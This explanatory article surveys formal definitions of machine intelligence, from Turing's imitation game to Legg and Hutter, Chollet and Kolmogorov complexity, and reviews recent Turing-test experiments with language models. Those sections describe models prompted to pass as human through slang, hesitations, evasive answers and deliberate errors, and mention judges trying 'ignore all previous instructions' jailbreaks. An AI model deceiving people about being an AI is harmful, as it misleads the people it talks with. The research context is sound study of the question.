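# Formal Definitions of Machine Intelligence and Why None Became Standard

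## What is a formal definition of intelligence, and how can we tell whether it succeeded?

A formal definition of intelligence is stated in mathematical terms and is exact enough to score every system it covers or classify it as intelligent or not. Such a definition would be useful to researchers in artificial intelligence (AI), who constantly call one system more intelligent than another. Three attempts at a formal definition are far better known than the rest.

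In 1950, the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the imitation game, in which a judge holds typed conversations and tries to tell a machine from a human. He thought the question of whether machines can think was too ill-defined to answer, and he wanted to replace it with one that people could settle by running a test.

*Universal Intelligence* (2007), by the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, scores an agent by the reward it can expect across all environments that a computer could simulate, giving more weight to simpler environments. Legg and Hutter wanted a single scale for humans, dogs, flies, robots and chatbots that didn't depend on particular senses, goals or hardware.

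In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, or how much new skill a system gains relative to its prior knowledge and its training. He wanted to give AI research a goal and a way to measure progress toward it.

None of these became a standard definition, meaning one that people in a field use by default, including those who disagree on other matters.

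### The variety of informal definitions

People understand the word "intelligent" in everyday use. Legg and Hutter give the examples of a friend who got an A in calculus and a cat that hides when it hears the word "vet". Defining the word is harder. Their survey *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007) lists 70-odd definitions: 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and groups of experts, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers.

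Three examples show how much the psychologists' definitions vary. Lewis Terman, who developed the Stanford-Binet IQ test, called intelligence "the ability to carry on abstract thinking". Herbert Woodrow called it "the capacity to acquire capacity". Edwin Boring wrote in 1923 that it is "what is measured by intelligence tests". These definitions give different results when used to compare a bright four-year-old with an average adult. Terman's ranks the adult higher, because the adult reasons better in the abstract. Woodrow's arguably ranks the child higher, because the child has more still to learn and learns it quickly. Boring's gives no ranking until someone picks a test, and IQ tests usually score children only against others of the same age.

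Legg and Hutter thought that definitions of intelligence disagree less than they seem to. They read most of them as describing an agent that interacts with its surroundings, succeeds at some goal there and adapts when its goals or surroundings change. A more recent survey, *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025), partly supports this view. It collected complete responses from 303 researchers in language processing, machine learning, neuroscience and other fields. When asked which of ten criteria were relevant to intelligence, 86% chose generalization, 83% chose adaptability and 83% chose reasoning.

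Choosing the same survey answers is easier than agreeing on a definition, though. Højer and colleagues concede that "reasoning" lacks a clear definition and may have meant different things to different respondents, and 62% of respondents did not believe that any adequate test of intelligence exists. Another 86 people began the survey without finishing it, many stopping just before the questions about intelligence. Højer and colleagues take this as a sign that researchers find it hard to specify what they mean, which is plausible, although people abandon online surveys for many reasons.

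The vagueness has practical effects. In 2023 a Microsoft team reported "sparks" of artificial general intelligence (AGI, a term with several competing definitions) in the language model GPT-4. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), both sides of the debate largely agreed about what the model had done but disagreed about whether it counted as AGI.

### Concepts, procedures, equations and benchmarks

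People easily confuse an informal concept with an operational definition, a formal definition or a benchmark. Physical fitness is a convenient example because it is familiar.

The informal concept of fitness is whatever people have in mind when they call someone fit, and it can cover a marathon runner, a weightlifter and a spry eighty-year-old. An operational definition replaces that concept with a test, such as how far a person can run in twelve minutes. A formal definition would be an equation. It might define fitness as a person's average performance over every physical task a human body can attempt, with a stated weight for each task. That equation would give everyone a definite score, even though nobody could run all the trials needed to find it. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing competitors, such as the decathlon with its ten events and points table.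 In AI, the competitors are computer systems, and the tasks might be classifying images or solving puzzles.

Anyone can apply an operational definition, but the work of the physicist Percy Bridgman shows the weakness of such definitions. He argued in 1927 that a concept means nothing more than the operations people use to measure it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), Bridgman accepted that measuring a table with a ruler and measuring the distance to the moon by the travel time of light involve two different concepts, which scientists may call by one name only because the two methods agree where they overlap. By the same reasoning, a twelve-minute run and a bench press define two different kinds of fitness, and every intelligence test defines a different kind of intelligence. Philosophers and psychologists now mostly regard this position as extreme.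 One reason to resist it is that nobody could then criticize a test for measuring intelligence badly, since intelligence would be defined as whatever the test measures.

A benchmark need not define anything, because its designers may only want to know which system does best on its tasks. Chollet credits benchmarks with driving much of the progress in AI, because every team faces the same test and can repeat it easily. But he also notes that when people optimize for one number, as in the machine-learning competitions on the website Kaggle, the winning entries are often too specialized to use on the real problem behind the contest. A high score is therefore weak evidence of intelligence in the informal sense unless someone has argued separately that the tasks capture it.

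### Kolmogorov complexity

Legg and Hutter's definition and Chollet's both use Kolmogorov complexity, a measure of how much information a single object contains. Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at it independently in the 1960s. According to *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025), Solomonoff came to it from the problem of induction, Kolmogorov from information and Chaitin from randomness.

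To find an object's complexity, one writes the object as a string of binary digits (bits) and looks for the shortest computer program that prints this string and then stops. The length of that program is the Kolmogorov complexity of the string. In symbols,

K(x) = min { ℓ(p) : U(p) = x }

where x is the string, p is a program, ℓ(p) is the program's length in bits, and U is the reference machine, the computer on which the programs run. U has to be universal, which means that with suitable instructions it can imitate any other computer.

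Legg and Hutter illustrate the idea with a string of a trillion zeros. Its complexity is very low because a program can print it by repeating "print 0" a trillion times, and the number one trillion takes just 40 bits to write down. But a string that records a trillion tosses of a fair coin almost certainly has no pattern for a program to exploit, so the shortest program that prints it must contain the whole string and is about a trillion bits long.

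Most strings are patternless, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) gives the exact bound, which implies that fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself. The digits of π seem random, but their complexity is low because a short program can produce as many of them as one likes.

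The length of a program obviously depends on the language. Suppose the shortest Java program for some string is 5,000 bits long, and the reference machine runs only the older language LISP. A programmer can write, once and for all, a LISP program that translates and runs Java. Placing the 5,000-bit Java program after this translator gives a LISP program that prints the same string. The complexity in LISP therefore exceeds the complexity in Java by at most the length of the translator, and a translator in the other direction gives the reverse bound. For any two universal machines there is thus a constant c such that

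|K₁(x) − K₂(x)| ≤ c for every string x.

By the invariance theorem, changing the universal reference machine changes a string's Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant that does not depend on the string. The choice of machine therefore makes little difference for long strings.

The constant c is the same for all strings, but it need not be small. For example, a universal machine can be altered so that the one-bit program "0" prints one particular random string of a trillion bits, while any program that begins with "1" runs as it did before. The altered machine is still universal, but that string now has a complexity of one bit. According to *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008), Kolmogorov expected reasonable machines to differ by hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands, but this was a hope about which machines people would choose, and the theorem does not guarantee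 it. *Two-Dimensional Kolmogorov Complexity and Validation of the Coding Theorem Method by Compressibility* (2012) notes that the constant matters most for short strings, where it can dominate the result. Legg and Hutter's measure of universal intelligence has the same problem because it halves an environment's weight for each extra bit of complexity. Environments with short descriptions therefore account for most of the score, and a shift of ten bits changes a weight about a thousandfold.

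A second difficulty with Kolmogorov complexity is that no program can compute it for every string. The proof adapts Berry's paradox, which Bédard states using the phrase "the smallest number that cannot be described by twenty syllables or less". The phrase itself describes that number in nineteen syllables. Suppose a program could compute the complexity of any string, and that it was a million bits long. A slightly longer program could then go through all strings in order, use the first program to check each one, and print the first string with a complexity above two million. No program of two million bits or fewer can print that string, yet this one would do so with barely more than a million bits. Because of this contradiction, the supposed program cannot exist.

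Running all the shorter programs to see what they print does not help either. Some of them never stop, as *A Geometric Coding Theorem* (2026) explains, and no general method can distinguish these from programs that are merely slow. A search can still approximate the shortest length from above by keeping the shortest program found so far. Grünwald and Vitányi warn that this is excessively slow and that in general nobody can know whether the current estimate is good. Ordinary compression software such as gzip gives a quicker but crude estimate. It could not compress the binary digits of π, even though a short program can print them.

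A definition that contains K therefore gives every system an exact value that nobody can compute exactly. Legg and Hutter accepted this and defended it by comparing intelligence to randomness. If mathematicians defined a random sequence as one that passes a certain list of tests, someone could construct a perfectly regular sequence that passed them all. Legg and Hutter argued that it is better to define the ideal cleanly and then keep improving the tests for it. The argument is sound but depends on good tests being developed later, and they had also written that a definition of intelligence should ideally be "practically realisable as an effective intelligence test". Chollet put usefulness first and complained that existing definitions gave researchers nothing to act on or measure.

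### What would count as success

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap used the word "explication" for replacing an inexact concept with an exact one. In a standard example, people went from "warm" to "warmer than" to a temperature in degrees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* lists four things that Carnap wanted from the new concept. It should be exact, similar enough to the old concept to be used in its place, fruitful in the sense that people can state laws and build theories with it, and, other things being equal, simple. He did not think that any explication could be the correct one. When zoologists stopped counting whales as fish, they adopted a more useful category rather than discovering what the word "fish" really meant.

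If no definition of intelligence is the correct one, we have to judge each by its usefulness, which takes time. In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) applied Carnap's four criteria to six existing definitions, found none that was widely agreed upon, and proposed his own. He also observed that we can judge whether a definition is fruitful only later, by the theories that come to connect with it. As of the end of 2026, people have had 76 years to adopt Turing's proposal, 19 to adopt Legg and Hutter's, and seven to adopt Chollet's.

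Uptake is other people's use of a definition, and it comes in four kinds. The least demanding is citing the definition. Researchers can also prove results with it, which requires accepting its terms and finding that something follows from them. Kolmogorov complexity has been used this way in logic, statistics and theoretical computer science. Others may measure with the definition, applying it or an approximation of it to actual systems and reporting the values. Finally, people may base decisions on it, so that a value affects what a company releases, what a funder pays for or what a regulator permits. All four kinds count for more when they come from strangers than when they come from the people who proposed the definition and their students, and they count most when they come from opponents.

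IQ testing shows that people can use a test without having an opinion about the definition behind it. The US Army classified recruits with its Alpha and Beta intelligence tests, and schools and clinics have relied on similar tests ever since, although psychologists have never agreed on what intelligence is. Likewise, when a benchmark based on a definition becomes popular, its users may not have adopted the definition.

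Citation counts are the easiest figures to obtain, but they don't distinguish between the reasons for citing a work. Legg and Hutter's collection of definitions has 398 citations in SciVal, a commercial database of research statistics, but it is mainly a list, and people cite lists for many reasons. Højer and colleagues drew on it for the criteria in their questionnaire. Chollet cited Legg and Hutter for a summary of what others had said, then offered a different definition, and he cited the Turing test to call it a red herring. A test can also be famous without being a goal for researchers. In *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter wrote that few researchers were even aware of alternatives to the Turing test and its derivatives, but in *Universal Intelligence*, published the same year, they wrote that almost nobody in AI research was trying to pass it.

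## What did Turing propose, and did he mean it as a definition?

Turing (1950) began *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* with the question "Can machines think?" and set it aside in the first paragraph. He wrote that defining "machine" and "think" by their normal use would make the answer depend on something like a Gallup poll, which he thought absurd. He proposed replacing the question with a closely related one in "relatively unambiguous words".

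### The imitation game

The replacement starts with a game that involves no machine. An interrogator sits apart from a man and a woman, knows them only as X and Y, and exchanges typed messages with both to work out which is which. The man tries to make the interrogator guess wrong. If asked about his hair, he might claim that the longest strands are about nine inches. The woman tries to help, but typing that she is the woman is little help because the man can type the same thing.

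Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would decide wrongly as often as before. The philosopher Jack Copeland, who edited Turing's paper for a 2004 collection, points out that the game between the man and the woman sets the error rate that the machine has to match. Turing was less clear about whom the machine should imitate. The set-up suggests a woman, but later in the paper a man plays the machine's opponent, and Copeland thinks it unlikely that Turing wanted the machine to impersonate a woman.

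Typed messages hide the players' bodies and voices, because Turing did not want to penalise a machine for losing a beauty competition, just as he would not penalise a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. The interrogator can still ask about almost anything. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764 and, after about 30 seconds, gets the answer 105,621. The correct sum is 105,721. Turing did not comment on the error there, but he explained later in the paper that a machine playing the game would make arithmetical mistakes on purpose, since perfect accuracy would reveal that it was a machine.

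Turing allowed only digital computers in the game. This restriction matters less than it seems, because one digital computer with enough storage and speed can imitate any other, as his 1936 work on computability implied. He could therefore ask whether anyone could program a single computer to play well.

Turing predicted that in about fifty years people would program computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits (some 125 megabytes) to play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. The interrogator would therefore be wrong at least 30 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for pure guessing. Copeland notes that some commentators have mistakenly reported that the machine would deceive the interrogator 70 per cent of the time.

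Turing made a more cautious forecast two years later in a BBC radio debate, *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (Turing, Braithwaite and colleagues, 1952). Another participant, the mathematician Max Newman, supposed it would be a long time before a machine stood any chance "with no questions barred". Turing agreed and said "at least 100 years". The two forecasts are compatible because fooling some people for five minutes is much easier than withstanding unrestricted questioning.

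### Four ways to read the proposal

Many readers have taken the game as an operational definition, in which being intelligent means passing the test. *Moving beyond the Turing Test* (French, 2012) describes it this way. The philosopher Ned Block went further in a text for MIT's course *24.09x Minds and Machines* (2015), writing that Turing "wanted to define intelligence". This reading is understandable, because Turing did replace a vague question with a procedure.

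Turing called the game a "criterion". When the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson asked him on the radio whether he had a mechanical definition of thinking, Turing replied that he didn't want to give one, and that if he had to, he could only call thinking "a sort of buzzing that went on inside my head". He suggested calling machines that passed "Grade A" machines, to avoid begging the question of whether they think. He said that whether machines could pass was not the same question as whether they think, but was "near enough for our present purpose". Diane Proudfoot reports in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game* that several listeners complained to the BBC that the speakers had avoided giving a definition.

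*Why The Turing Test is AI's Biggest Blind Alley* traces the operational reading to commentators who turned Turing's "game" into a "test". That can't be the whole explanation, because Turing himself used the word "test" in 1950 and 1952.

Turing's text best fits the reading that passing the test is sufficient for thinking but not necessary. He himself raised the objection that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking, but fail because it is very different from what a person does. Similarly, if a man pretended to be a machine, his slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give him away at once. Turing called this objection "a very strong one" and answered only that it need not trouble anyone if a machine did succeed. Copeland compares passing to breathing unaided, which shows that a patient is alive, although a patient who can't do it may be alive too. A merely sufficient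 condition is not a definition, because it doesn't settle whether a machine that fails is thinking.

The philosopher James Moor argued in 1976 for a weaker claim, that passing is good inductive evidence of thinking. Douglas Stalker replied that a machine's success was better explained by its following a computational procedure, and Moor answered that intelligence explained it at least as well (Shieber, 2007, *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*). Some of Turing's remarks fit Moor's view. Turing compared the game to an oral examination, which examiners use to find out whether a student understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion".

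But evidence has to be evidence for something, and Turing had called the question "Can machines think?" "too meaningless to deserve discussion". Moor pointed out that if the original question has no meaning, nobody can judge whether the new one is a good replacement. Turing partly conceded this when he wrote that he could not altogether abandon the original question, because people would disagree about the substitution.

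Turing evidently wanted the game to change people's minds in 1950 and expected someone to play it later. His friend Robin Gandy remembered the paper as propaganda more than philosophy, and recalled Turing reading passages aloud with a smile and sometimes a giggle. The game could also be read as a thought experiment that nobody was meant to run, because when Turing considered why he shouldn't try it straight away, he answered that he was asking whether "there are imaginable computers which would do well", not whether existing ones would. But he called this "only the short answer", and near the end of the paper he wrote that the only really satisfactory support for his view would come from waiting until the end of the century "and then doing the experiment described".

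### What Turing left open

Anyone running Turing's experiment has to fill in details that he left vague or changed. In *Machines will think*, Gonçalves (2020) argues that the "Turing test" of later philosophy is at best loosely related to the several tests that Turing described between 1948 and 1952.

Turing gave the figure of five minutes in his forecast, but he never fixed a length for the game itself. Short conversations favour the machine because stock phrases can fill them. *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) gives the example of Joseph Weizenbaum's program, which imitated a psychiatrist by spotting key words such as "father" and returning a prepared question. It fooled people briefly, but rarely for long if they deliberately explored what it could do. A machine may pass after five minutes only because the judge hasn't yet reached the hard questions.

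Turing wrote of an "average interrogator" in 1950 and of a jury "who should not be expert about machines" in 1952. A pass from naive judges partly measures their gullibility. Expert judges might fail a machine that really is intelligent because they detect a "machinish" style. Block thought it silly to let the question of whether a machine thinks depend on how gullible or expert the judges happen to be.

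The pass mark is even less certain. A machine that misleads interrogators in 30 per cent of games would fulfil Turing's forecast. It would fail the standard that French attributes to him, which requires that the interrogator be unable to tell the machine from the person, because an interrogator who was only guessing would be wrong in half the games. Under Turing's own comparison, the result depends on how often men mislead the interrogator when they pretend to be women. The machine would pass if the men succeeded in 25 per cent of games and fail if they succeeded in 40 per cent, but Turing gave no figure for them. In 1952 he asked only that the machine deceive a "considerable proportion" of the jury.

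He also changed his mind about the human player, who was a woman in the first version of the game and a man later in the same paper. The 1952 broadcast version had no opponent, and the jury questioned one candidate at a time, sometimes a machine and sometimes a person. Copeland thinks this version is unfair to machines, because jurors who are determined not to be fooled can call every candidate a machine. At one contest in 2000, judges mistook people for computers ten times and never mistook a computer for a person. In the three-player game, one candidate is certainly human, so being suspicious of both doesn't help the interrogator. The choice of human still matters, because a machine can pass more easily beside someone who answers in monosyllables than beside someone who works hard to help the interrogator.

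Even the isolation of the players matters. Shieber describes a six-line program that takes two tests at once by forwarding each judge's messages to the other, so both judges have a perfectly human conversation to which the program contributes nothing.

### Block's lookup table

Better rules could fix most of these problems. But Block's main argument is that no definition based on behaviour alone can work, so no set of rules would turn the test into a definition.

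He first strengthened the behavioural view. He removed the human judge and assumed, for the sake of argument, that someone could say exactly what makes a reply "sensible". He also required a general capacity, so that a system could not qualify by luck. On this account, a system is intelligent if it has the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of messages, including those it never receives.

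Block imagined programmers who list everything a judge could type at the start of an hour-long conversation and store a sensible reply to each. They then list everything the judge could type after each reply, and continue until the hour is covered. To keep the replies consistent, they write what a fictional Aunt Bertha would say. The finished machine finds the conversation so far in its table and prints the stored reply. It can converse for up to an hour as well as Aunt Bertha could, but it only looks up replies, so any intelligence the judge detects is hers. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had sketched the same objection in 1956.

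Block concluded that two systems could behave identically in every actual and possible situation, yet only one might be intelligent, because they process information differently. He still allowed that an intelligent system could work differently from humans. He thought that if Martians wrote for our journals and made films we enjoyed, it would be "crude human chauvinism" to call them unintelligent because their psychological mechanisms differed from ours.

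Block's objection is hard to answer if Turing's test is a definition, because a definition has to hold in every possible case and one possible counterexample, however impractical, is enough to refute it. Copeland replies that Turing was not offering a definition. Turing needed to claim only that any machine that passes in the actual world thinks, and nobody could actually build or search a table like Block's. Proudfoot credits Turing and Newman with making this point on the radio, where Newman said that a brute-force search could take "thousands of millions of years". But Newman was talking about analysing every possible game of chess, so Copeland is right to treat the exchange as only a hint of how Turing might have replied.

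### How large the table would have to be

The computer scientist Stuart Shieber turned the practical reply into a calculation. He borrowed the idea of an interactive proof, in which a prover convinces a verifier of a claim by answering unpredictable challenges.

Suppose the prover claims that two large networks of points and lines have different structures, and the verifier can't check this herself. She secretly picks one of the networks, rearranges its points, and asks him which one it was. If the structures differ, a sufficiently powerful prover can always tell. If they are the same, he can only guess, and he will be right half the time. He would guess right twenty times in a row only about once in a million attempts. With more rounds, the verifier can make the chance of error as small as she likes, though she never obtains a logical proof.

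Shieber treats the judge in a Turing test as the verifier. He first has to get from the questions a judge asks to those she might have asked. Suppose a machine can respond sensibly to no more than half of all possible sequences of messages. If the judge picks k sequences at random, the chance that the machine will handle more than three-quarters of them is less than

e^(−k/16).

That is about 1 in 500 for 100 sequences and about 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000, so a good score on a large sample is very strong evidence of a general capacity. Real judges don't choose their questions at random, and Shieber offers interactive proof as an analogy rather than a theorem. But he points out that a judge who adapts her questions to earlier answers can sometimes expose a weak machine faster.

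To have a general capacity, a machine that relies on memory would need a table with a reply to anything a judge might say. English text carries about one bit of information per character, so a judge could say roughly 2ⁿ different things in n characters, and each extra character doubles the number of replies the table must contain. Covering only half of the possible conversations would shrink the table no more than shortening them by one character.

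Shieber then estimated how much information the universe could hold. He assumed that the smallest region able to store one bit is about 10⁻³⁵ metres across, which allows 10¹⁰⁵ bits per cubic metre. The part of the universe that could affect any given place has a volume of at most 10⁷⁹ cubic metres, for a total of 10¹⁸⁴ bits. He generously rounded this up to 10²⁰⁰. The table outgrows the universe when

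2ⁿ > 10²⁰⁰, or n > 200 × log₂10 ≈ 664.

Shieber puts this at 670 characters, or about 140 words, which a person can speak in less than a minute. A judge who types 40 words a minute would need about three and a half minutes to type them, not counting time to read replies.

The result barely depends on the estimate of how much information the universe can store. More recent theory puts the figure nearer 10¹²⁰ bits, which lowers the limit to about 400 characters. If the estimate of 10²⁰⁰ bits were too small by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, the judge would still need only about 800 words.

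A machine that passes repeated tests of this length, with no restriction on the questions, is therefore not using Block's table and must be working out its replies more compactly. Shieber accepts that the table is logically possible, and he doesn't claim to have shown that passing is sufficient for intelligence. Someone who believes that thinking requires consciousness, for example, can still deny that such a machine thinks. Shieber's argument removes the strongest reason for distrusting a pass in practice, but it doesn't refute Block's case against a behavioural definition.

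### The objection that the test measures humanness

Other critics have worried mainly that an intelligent machine could fail the test. Robert French argued in 1990 that a judge could identify the machine by testing for associations that people unconsciously build up over a lifetime. For instance, people recognise the word "butter" slightly faster after seeing "bread". A judge could measure such effects in a group of people the day before the test and then see which candidate matched them. In *Peeking behind the screen* (2000), French argued that no computer could pass a rigorous test unless it had experienced the world as humans do, and that the right questions could reveal even physical differences between the candidates.

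Copeland replies to French that Turing let the interrogator ask questions but not measure reaction times, and excluded experts on machines from the jury. This answers French's example of "bread" and "butter", which depends on measuring reaction times, but is a weaker answer to questions that need no equipment, such as how well an invented word would suit a breakfast cereal. Language models have since learned many human associations from text alone, which weakens French's claim that a machine would need human experience. This does not affect his more basic point that a test rewarding such associations tests for a human background, which an intelligent machine or Martian might not have.

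In *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford argued that passing the test is not a sensible goal for AI and that loyalty to Turing's vision had become "actively harmful" to the field. French came to a similar view by 2012, when he recommended building computers that interact with people instead of imitating them. Turing's own rules give these critics some support. In the 1952 broadcast he allowed the machine to delay its answers and make spelling mistakes to seem more human, and working on such tricks does not make a machine more intelligent.

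Turing had already given the best reply, which is that failing the test does not prove that a machine lacks intelligence. A machine that failed because of its odd taste in cereal names could still be highly intelligent. This reply defends the test as a sufficient condition for intelligence but not as a research goal, since a laboratory could make its machines much more intelligent without bringing them any closer to passing. The test is also limited as a measure, because it cannot rank two machines that both fail.

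## What happened when machines took the Turing test?

Researchers tested chatbots on human judges decades before large language models existed. In 1972, physicians read transcripts of conversations, some with people and some with Parry, a program that imitated paranoia, and struggled to tell which were which (Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues, *The Imitation Game According To Turing*, 2025).

### The Loebner Prize and Eugene Goostman

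Hugh Loebner started the Loebner Prize, an annual public contest that ran from 1991 to 2019. Under the first rules, judges talked with one contestant at a time about one topic the contestant had chosen, then ranked the contestants by how human they seemed. The best program each year won a bronze medal and a few thousand dollars, whether or not it fooled any judges. From 1994, a program could also win a silver medal and $25,000 for convincing half the jury, or a gold medal and $100,000. The organisers had originally offered the $100,000 for passing a typed test, but later reserved it for a machine with a robotic body, partly because some programs were getting better at the game without showing any capacity for thought. In 2004 they adopted Turing's three-player format.

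*The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever* (Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria, 2025) lists the usual complaints about the contest: it rewarded deception over intelligence, relied on untrained judges who decided quickly, and encouraged gimmicks in the style of ELIZA, Weizenbaum's 1966 imitation psychiatrist.

In 2014 the University of Reading held a competition for the 60th anniversary of Turing's death and announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed. According to *Assessing LLMs in Art Contexts* (2025), Goostman convinced 33% of the judges at the event, held at the Royal Society in London, that it was human. The organisers took their pass mark of 30% from Turing's forecast about five-minute games. Copeland objected that Turing was predicting how well computers would play by the end of the century, not saying how to score the game. He also pointed out that the chatbot posed as a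 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which gave judges a reason to excuse its limited conversation. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had bet that a computer would pass by 2029, found the chatbot lacking and posted a transcript. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he expected a long period of dubious claims.

### Jones and Bergen's experiments

Two cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego made a much stronger claim in a March 2025 preprint. The journal PNAS published the final version, Jones and Bergen (2026), *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, in May 2026.

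Each judge exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time on a split screen for up to five minutes, then had to say which was the person. Jones and Bergen ran the experiment with 126 psychology undergraduates and repeated it with 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Every participant played eight rounds, four as judge and four as the human contestant. The software assigned the machines at random, and the researchers publicly registered their hypotheses in advance. They analysed 1,023 games. A typical conversation had about four messages from each side.

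The machines were ELIZA, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o. All the language models received a basic prompt that told them they were in a Turing test and should convince the judge they were human. It also included some recent news and the instructions that human players saw. In some games, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa also received a persona prompt, which told them to write like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

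The table gives the share of games in which the judge picked the machine as the human. A judge guessing at random would do so 50% of the time.

| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona prompt | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona prompt | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, basic prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
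| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

With the persona prompt, GPT-4.5 beat its human opponents significantly more than half the time with both the students and the Prolific participants. LLaMa did so only with the Prolific participants, and the students' verdicts on it were statistically no better than guesses.

A score near 50% could also mean that the judges weren't trying, so the study included ELIZA as a check. The judges recognised it as a machine about three times in four, so they could evidently tell some machines from people. GPT-4o's low score is less informative because it was tested without the persona prompt. In an earlier study, where judges talked to one contestant at a time, GPT-4o with a persona passed as human 77% of the time.

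Judges made small talk in 61% of games and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50%. They tested knowledge or reasoning, as Turing had imagined, in only 12%. They were most accurate when they typed something bizarre or tried a "jailbreak", such as telling the other player to ignore all previous instructions, but few did either. Questions about the weather or human experiences worked worst. Judges mentioned linguistic style most often when explaining their verdicts. Some chose ELIZA as the human because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI.

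These habits limit what the result can show. Shieber's argument that a machine which handles a large sample of questions must have a general capacity depends on the questions being varied, and judges who mostly ask about someone's day sample only a small part of conversation. But Block's lookup table is not a plausible explanation for the pass. LLaMa's 405 billion parameters take up about 6.5 trillion bits at 16 bits each. By Shieber's reckoning, a table with a reply to everything a judge might say would exceed that size after 43 characters, so the model must be producing its replies in some more compact way.

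### The effect of the persona prompt

GPT-4.5 had the same knowledge and ability to reason in both conditions, but telling it to play a particular character who used slang raised its score from 36% to 73%. The increase therefore can't reflect greater intelligence in any ordinary sense. With the basic prompt, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA, although it could do many things that ELIZA could not. A measure of intelligence should separate those two systems even when GPT-4.5 is given only the basic prompt.

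Temtsin and colleagues noticed that the persona in an earlier study by Jones and Bergen, a laconic young person who made spelling mistakes and didn't take the game seriously, strongly resembled Eugene Goostman. They suspected that the prompt, rather than the model, explained the pass.

Jones and Bergen reply that every program, including ELIZA, depends on human instructions, and that developers could train the same behaviour into a model so that it needed no prompt. A language model without any prompt would fail simply because it would admit to being an AI. They add that simple tricks can't fully explain the result, because the machine had to seem more human than the actual person in at least half the games. These are good reasons to say that the models passed, but weaker reasons to think that passing measures intelligence. Jones and Bergen themselves suggest that the test measures humanlikeness.

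They also thought it significant that the models couldn't work out for themselves how to be convincing. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen said the models could seem human but were perhaps less good at knowing what that required. A later experiment suggests this limitation may not have lasted. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) described their planned Turing test to a language model and asked it to write the prompt. It recommended incomplete sentences, small hesitations, forgotten details and the occasional evasive answer. ChatGPT 5.2 then played 36 games in Finnish using this prompt plus an instruction to match the length of the human's answers. Judges identified the human correctly in 17 games and incorrectly in 16, and were undecided in three.

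Segersven and Henttonen predicted that the model would fail, because models have seen much less Finnish than English and everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the written language. The judges expected the same weakness. In 23 exchanges they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human, but they were right in only two. However, 36 games might easily be too few to show whether judges could pick the human 60 or 65% of the time.

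### Longer conversations and better judges

Many critics thought five minutes was too short, so Jones and Bergen ran a third experiment, in which 205 people from Prolific played 396 games of exactly 15 minutes each. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5. With the persona prompt, judges picked GPT-5 as the human in 59% of games and LLaMa in 56%, against 17% for ELIZA. Conversations had nearly three times as many messages as before, but this did not help the judges identify the language models.

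Temtsin and colleagues got the opposite result with GPT-4-Turbo, an older OpenAI model. They set no time limit, and 36 of their 37 judges identified the machine, after an average of about 14 minutes. The extra time probably doesn't explain this, since judges who took longer were no more accurate than those who decided quickly. The prompt may matter more, because it had the model answer in formal language, almost the opposite of the persona that worked for GPT-4.5.

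In the same study, Temtsin and colleagues also ran 37 games between a man and a woman, and the man deceived the judge in 21 of them, or 57%. Turing had not given this figure, but under his original comparison it is the rate a machine has to match. GPT-4-Turbo fell far short at 3%. Goostman's 33% would also have been a clear failure, GPT-4.5's 73% a pass, and LLaMa's 56% a near tie, although comparing results from different groups of judges is only a rough guide.

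In the Finnish games, the judges had no time limit and took between 30 and 100 minutes. Each participant was answering another judge's questions at the same time, and the median judge asked only five questions, so the test was much easier than its length suggests.

Other critics blame the judges. Rahimov and colleagues object that Jones and Bergen didn't check whether participants understood the rules and paid no bonus for correct answers. They compared a simple test, in which people chatted with one machine for two minutes, with a stricter one that offered two simultaneous chats, five minutes, a quiz on the rules and a bonus. When the model had a persona prompt, 44% of 41 judges were right in the simple test, compared with 71% of 31 in the stricter one. The conditions clearly matter, but the experiment changed several at once, so it can't show which one helped. It also used Llama 3.2 1B,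 which has about one four-hundredth as many parameters as the LLaMa that passed, so its results are weak evidence about stronger models.

Rahimov and colleagues also argue that a score above 50% is a sign of a badly run test, because a perfect imitation of a human could only tie with one. But as Jones and Bergen answer, judges compare each player with what they expect of humans and machines, not with real human behaviour, so a machine can fit those expectations better than a person does. For example, a person who writes stiffly can lose to a machine instructed to write casually.

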